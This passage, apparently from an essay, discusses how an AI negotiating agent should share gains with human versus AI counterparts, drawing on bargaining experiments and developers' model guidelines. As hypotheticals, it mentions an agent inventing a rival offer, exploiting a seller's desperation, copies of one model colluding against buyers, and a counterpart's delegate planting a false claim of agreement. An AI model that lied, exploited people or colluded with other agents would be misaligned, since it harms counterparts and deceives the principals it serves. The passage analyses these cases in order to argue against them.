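where γ is how strongly the dictator wants to follow the norm. With N = $5 and γ = 1/6, the gift is $2. Suppose the same dictator gives only 50 cents to an AI delegate whose principal will receive the money. One explanation is that the norm is still $5 but γ has fallen to 1/9. Another is that γ is still 1/6 but the dictator now thinks the delegate should get only $3.50. The first dictator has the same ideal and less motivation to follow it, while the second has a different ideal.

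Removing the temptation to keep money would distinguish them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a redistribution game in which participants reallocate money between two strangers and get none of it themselves. Researchers could similarly ask people to divide $10 between a person and an AI delegate acting for another person. Participants would have no selfish reason to depart from their ideal, so under the model they would give the delegate exactly N. Those with the same ideal for both would split the money equally, however selfish they are in a dictator game, while those whose ideal favours human partners would give the delegate $3.50 and the person $6.50.

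## Should an aligned agent treat human and artificial counterparts alike?

Anyone who builds an AI agent has to decide how it should treat human and machine partners, and people's habits are a questionable model. Participants in the experiments often gave less to a machine even when it acted for a person, and many did not cooperate with a machine that had just cooperated with them. An agent with the same habits would repeat them in every deal it made.

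An aligned agent does what the people it works for legitimately want, within ethical limits that they can't remove. Suppose an agent is buying a used bicycle for someone who would pay up to $60, from a seller who would accept as little as $50. A sale creates a gain of $10, which the price divides between buyer and seller. At $55 each gains $5, while at $51 the buyer gains $9 and the seller $1. The seller may be writing her own messages or using an AI delegate, and the buyer's agent may not know which.

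This is close to an ultimatum game, except that a human proposer who offers half gives up her own money, while the agent gives up the buyer's. A buyer who asked for the lowest price could fairly object if the agent paid $55 just to make the split equal. Any duty the agent has to the seller must come from what the buyer would owe the seller, or from limits on what a buyer may ask an agent to do.

### Sharing, honesty and exploitation

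The agent might have duties to share the gain fairly, to deal honestly and not to exploit the seller. Exploiting her means using her weakness or trust to get terms she would otherwise refuse.

An agent can meet one of these duties and break another. An agent that invents a rival offer to get the price down from $58 to $55 splits the gain equally, but it lies. An agent that learns the seller's rent is due tomorrow, offers $51 and refuses to move tells no lies, but it exploits her desperation. An honest agent may also pay $51 to a seller who is in no hurry but bargains badly, and most people wouldn't call that exploitation.

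The duty to share is the duty most likely not to apply to an artificial counterpart, because somebody has to be able to benefit, and a program that acts for nobody may have no use for $5.

Some reasons for honesty apply to both human and artificial counterparts. Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* quotes a passage of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models that gives the growing influence of AI as a reason for AI systems to be especially honest, because people need to be able to trust what these systems tell them. That reason is about people, so it doesn't directly rule out lying to a program. But programs store and forward messages, and a false statement about a rival offer can end up in a price record that people consult. An agent that tries to lie only to machines could also lie to a person by mistaking them for a machine.

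The duty not to exploit falls somewhere in between. Draining an ownerless program's account through a flaw in its code may harm nobody, but the agent has to be sure that nobody owns the program or relies on it. An agent that looks for such flaws whenever it believes no person is involved will sometimes be wrong about that.

### Four positions

Equal treatment means that the agent ignores whether its counterpart is a person or a program. The best reason for this is that identity is hard to verify. Suppose an agent deals with 100 people and 900 programs and correctly identifies 95% of each group. It will class five people as programs and 45 programs as people, so nearly a third of the 140 counterparts it classes as people will be programs.

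Classification errors get worse once the classification affects the price. If passing as a person is worth $4 a deal, the programs' owners have a reason to make them pass. If half of the 900 programs succeed, they will outnumber the 95 correctly classified people by more than four to one. People whom the agent mistakes for programs still get the worse terms. In the three-player bargaining experiment, people labelled as AI earned about 18% less.

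However, programs are much easier to copy than people. Suppose an agent has to divide $1,000 equally among ten applicants, and one of them enters 90 extra programs. Each of the 100 applicants now gets $10, so he collects $910. Treating every counterpart equally then gives most of the money to whoever runs the most software. It also makes the agent spend its principal's money on programs that can't benefit from it.

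**Priority for humans** avoids that waste. We know that people have interests, but not whether programs do. A bias toward other AI agents is also a danger. Language models have preferred AI-written descriptions in some experiments, and if agents that do much of the world's buying and selling gave slightly better terms to other agents, people who bargain for themselves would steadily lose money to those who use AI.

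A rule that favors human counterparts over AI ones can disadvantage people, because many AI agents negotiate on someone's behalf. A large company that hires a human negotiator could get better terms than a poorer person who can afford only a cheap AI delegate. Defenders of the rule can reply that priority should go to the people who gain or lose from the deal, whoever negotiates it. That answers the objection, but the rule then depends on whom the counterpart represents rather than on whether the counterpart is human.

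Under **treatment by representation**, the agent treats a counterpart according to the person who will bear the result. A delegate gets the terms its principal would get, and a program that represents nobody gets no share. Claims-based fairness implies this rule if everyone who will receive money has an equal claim. The rule also deals with the copied applicants, because 91 programs acting for one person share one claim.

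The agent has to find out whom its counterpart represents, which is difficult because a delegate can lie about its principal as easily as about whether it is human or artificial. For many principals, it is also unclear how to weigh their gains. A pension fund's delegate may act for 50,000 retired teachers, each of whom gains a hundredth of a cent from an extra $5. If the agent adds up their gains, the fund has the same claim to the $5 as a single seller, but an agent following a rule that gives more to the needy would have to consider how little each teacher gains.

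**Treatment by moral status** depends on whether the counterpart's own interests matter. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Long, Sebo and colleagues argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or robustly agentic, either of which might give them interests that count morally. They want companies to start preparing. Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic as wanting neither to overstate nor to dismiss the chance that Claude is a moral patient (a being whose interests matter for its own sake).

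Under this uncertainty, an agent can scale a claim by the chance that it exists. If the agent gives a program a 10% chance of having a full claim, the program should get 91 cents of the $10 under the formula from the previous section.

The 91 cents is hard to take seriously. Even a program with interests may not care about money, and might care more about whether someone deletes it or makes it do distressing work. Having interests also doesn't entitle it to half of every bargain. Most people think it is wrong to hurt a dog without thinking that the seller's dog should get part of the price of her bicycle.

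Scaling also brings back the problem of copies, because a thousand programs with a weight of 0.1 each would together count as much as 100 people. Someone could then create a large moral claim by renting computers for an afternoon. Moral uncertainty is a better reason to avoid cruelty to programs than to pay them with a principal's money, because avoiding cruelty usually requires little sacrifice.

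### Fair offers and firm refusals

An agent has to decide what to accept as well as what to give, and if it yields to every machine, machines can exploit its principal. If the agent accepts any positive share of a $10 gain, a program that has learned this will offer $1 each time. Over 100 deals, the agent's principal gets $100 instead of the $500 that equal splits would bring.

A firm agent may also influence how other people bargain. In *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026) mathematically modelled a population playing the ultimatum game, with 100 human proposers and 100 human responders. Roles are fixed, and any proposer can meet any responder. Proposers have $10 to divide and offer either $5 or $1, while responders either accept either offer or insist on $5. They then added AI agents that always offered $5 or always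 insisted on it.

The AI agents never change. The humans learn by comparing themselves with another player in the same role, human or AI, and copying that player's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × (other's payoff − own payoff)))

where the payoffs are fractions of the $10 and β is how much people care about the difference. When β is 0.1, people copy almost at random. They copy someone who earns $5 more than they do 51% of the time, and someone who earns the same 50% of the time. When β is 100, they almost always copy a player who earns noticeably more and almost never copy one who earns less.

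Strict AI responders spread fairness better than generous AI proposers. With β at 0.1, a single AI responder was enough to make both human proposers and human responders settle on $5. A single AI proposer also made human proposers settle on $5, but only some human responders came to insist on that amount. With β at 100, AI proposers had no effect, while 58 or more AI responders produced full fairness.

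The difference comes from the payoffs. A strict responder rejects a stingy offer and leaves the proposer with nothing, which gives the proposer a reason to offer more. But responders have no reason to become strict when a proposer is generous, because those who would have accepted $1 also get the $5.

The figure of 58 needs more caution than the contrast between the roles. A fair offer always earns the proposer $5, while a stingy offer earns $9 from a lenient responder and nothing from a strict one, so fair offers pay better only when more than four in nine responders are strict. If all 100 humans start out lenient, that requires more than 80 strict AI responders. With 58, a stingy offer still earns about $5.70 on average. When people almost always copy whoever earns more, it is hard to see how fair offers could take over.

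The result with a single AI responder has a different weakness. When people copy others almost at random, their behavior drifts, and an agent that never changes its strategy pulls the drift toward that strategy. An unchanging agent that accepted every offer would presumably spread leniency in the same way.

Song and colleagues also tried an AI proposer that offers $5 only to responders who insist on it and $1 to everyone else. They assumed that these agents know in advance what each responder will accept. With β at 100, about eight of the agents had the same effect as 58 strict responders. But if every human proposer is stingy, strict responders again earn less than lenient ones. A strict responder averages 37 cents, all of it from the eight agents, while a lenient one earns $1.

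Even if this method works, it promotes fairness by underpaying anyone who doesn't demand it. The people who accept $1 out of $10 in real life will often be those who most need the dollar. To teach other people to share, an agent that followed this strategy would break the duty not to exploit.

The model also leaves out the partner effect by assuming that people copy an AI as readily as they copy a person and respond to its refusals as they would to a person's. In Osaka, however, people made lower opening offers to an AI than to one another. If proposers see a strict AI as an exception, they may offer it $5 and keep offering people $1.

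When an agent that refuses low offers turns down $1 out of $10, its principal loses the dollar, and the benefit goes to responders whom the proposer meets later. A principal who can afford the loss may be glad to set an example, but the agent should ask first. The agent has no reason to be firmer with machines than with people, since the offer is equally bad from either.

### What developers ask of their models

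Two of the largest AI companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from Claude. Anthropic treats the document as the final authority, so any other training or instruction should be consistent with it.

The constitution separates Claude's principals, whose instructions it acts on, from third parties, whose interests it should still take into account. The delegate on the other side of a bargain is normally not a principal. *Claude’s Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too* quotes the rule that Claude should be courteous to non-principal AI agents if they are courteous in return, does not have to follow their instructions, and should judge from the context how to treat them.

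This is a form of reciprocity, since the courtesy depends on how the other agent behaves and not on its moral status or whom it represents, although an agent that judges from context could consider both. Courtesy also requires giving up almost nothing. The rule leaves open how much of the $10 a polite delegate should get.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models which take more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version's core values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Care includes attending to the circumstances of "those affected". The price affects a seller whether or not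 a machine acts for her, so an agent that follows this value has a reason to consider her circumstances even when it is dealing only with the machine.

Several rules in OpenAI's Model Spec bear on bargaining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that manipulation by third parties is now one of the spec's three main categories of risk. A model also may not get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly, so an agent that may not deceive a seller can't have another agent do it. It should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task looks like a simulation, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise. An agent that followed the same principle in a bargain would not assume that a strange counterpart was part of a test.

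The rules on authority protect the principal. The Model Spec of a year earlier (OpenAI, 2025) gave no authority to quoted text or tool output unless a higher instruction granted it, and Mowshowitz finds this chain of command essentially unchanged. If the seller's delegate writes that the buyer has agreed to pay $60, the agent can treat the message as a claim to check and need not follow any instruction in it.

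Both companies therefore give people priority in controlling the agent, which is different from giving them a larger share of a bargain. For example, an agent can refuse every instruction from a seller's delegate and still pay the seller $55.

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave this way. Finding out what the models do still requires experiments with partner labels.

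### Five cases

The table applies a simple version of each position to the bicycle sale. It shows how much of the $10 gain the counterpart would get if the agent could set the price and its principal had given no instructions about sharing.

| Counterpart | Equal treatment | Priority for humans | Treatment by representation | Treatment by moral status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A delegate for a poor seller | $5 | Less than $5 if the agent looks only at the delegate | At least $5 | $5 for the seller's sake |
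| A copy of the agent | $5 | Less than $5 if the agent looks only at the copy | $5 if it acts for another person | $5 if it acts for another person, perhaps slightly more |
| An ownerless program | $5 | As little as it will accept | As little as it will accept | Perhaps a small amount |
| A person labelled AI | $5 | $5 only if the agent discovers the mistake | $5 if the agent knows that a person gets the money | $5 only if the agent discovers the mistake |
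| A counterpart that will not say | $5 | Depends on the agent's guess | Depends on the agent's guess | Depends on the agent's guess |

Treatment by representation gives the most defensible answers when the agent knows the facts, but equal treatment does better when the agent lacks them. The agent can combine the two by assuming that a counterpart represents someone until good evidence shows otherwise.

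Suppose a delegate for a poor seller mentions that the seller needs the money by Friday. An agent that cares only about price would now offer $51. The duty not to exploit rules this out, and the agent can obey it without checking whether the seller really needs the money by Friday, because it only has to make the same offer it would have made to a seller in no hurry.

Paying her more than $55 because she is poor is different. If reporting hardship raises the price, every delegate will soon report it, and the agent cannot tell which reports are true. The extra money would also be a gift from the buyer, so the buyer should decide whether to give it. The agent can tell the buyer what the delegate said and ask.

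Even if the seller's delegate runs on the same model as the buyer's agent, it still works for the seller, and the shared model doesn't make the seller's claim any stronger or weaker. If the buyer's agent offered better terms because the delegate is a copy of itself, the buyer would pay more as a result.

Some decision theorists would see a reason for an agent to cooperate with copies of itself. Under functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, an agent treats its choice as the output of a fixed function, so it takes into account that a copy in the same situation will make the same choice. As Mowshowitz points out in *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, Anthropic's constitution contains no explicit discussion of the theory.

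The argument is weaker in a sale, because the buyer's agent and the seller's agent face different decisions. It applies better to two agents selling similar bicycles, which is worrying because cooperation between copies can amount to collusion against everyone else. If each expects the other to choose as it does, both may hold out for $60, and buyers lose the whole $10. A counterpart could also pretend to be a copy to make the agent less cautious.

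If someone writes a program to trade used goods and later abandons it, and nobody can withdraw its money, the agent owes the program no share of the gains from trade. If the program will sell a bicycle for $50.01, the buyer may as well buy it at that price.

The agent should still describe the bicycle truthfully and keep its agreements. Other traders may read the program's records, and the agent could be wrong that there is no owner. If it later finds one, a low price reached honestly is much easier to defend than one obtained by lying.

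A website may wrongly mark a seller's account as automated when a woman is writing the messages herself. An agent that gives priority to humans would then offer her worse terms, which defeats the purpose of the policy. Equal treatment gets the right result without the agent having to check whether she is human. Treating counterparts according to whom they represent also works if the agent asks who will receive the money, since the answer is the same whether a person or an AI is writing.

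It is better for an agent to ask whether a person receives the money than whether its counterpart is human. To prove it is human, a counterpart may have to hand over an identity document or pass a test that software can also pass. The agent can often see from an ordinary payment record that the money goes to a person's account, without learning who wrote the messages.

If a counterpart will not say whether it is human or artificial, its silence is weak evidence of which it is. The seller may value her privacy, a company may have told its delegate not to discuss its clients, or the counterpart may hope that the agent will guess in its favour.

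The agent can still be honest and avoid exploitation without knowing whom it is dealing with. Only the price depends on its guess about whether a person stands to gain. Paying $55 when nobody benefits wastes $4 of its principal's money compared with paying $51, while paying $51 when a person is behind the messages leaves her $4 short of an equal split. An agent that considered these mistakes equally bad would pay $55 whenever it thought someone probably stood to gain, and most software that sells things does so for somebody. It shouldn't offer a better price in return for an answer it can't check, because every counterpart would then claim to represent a person.
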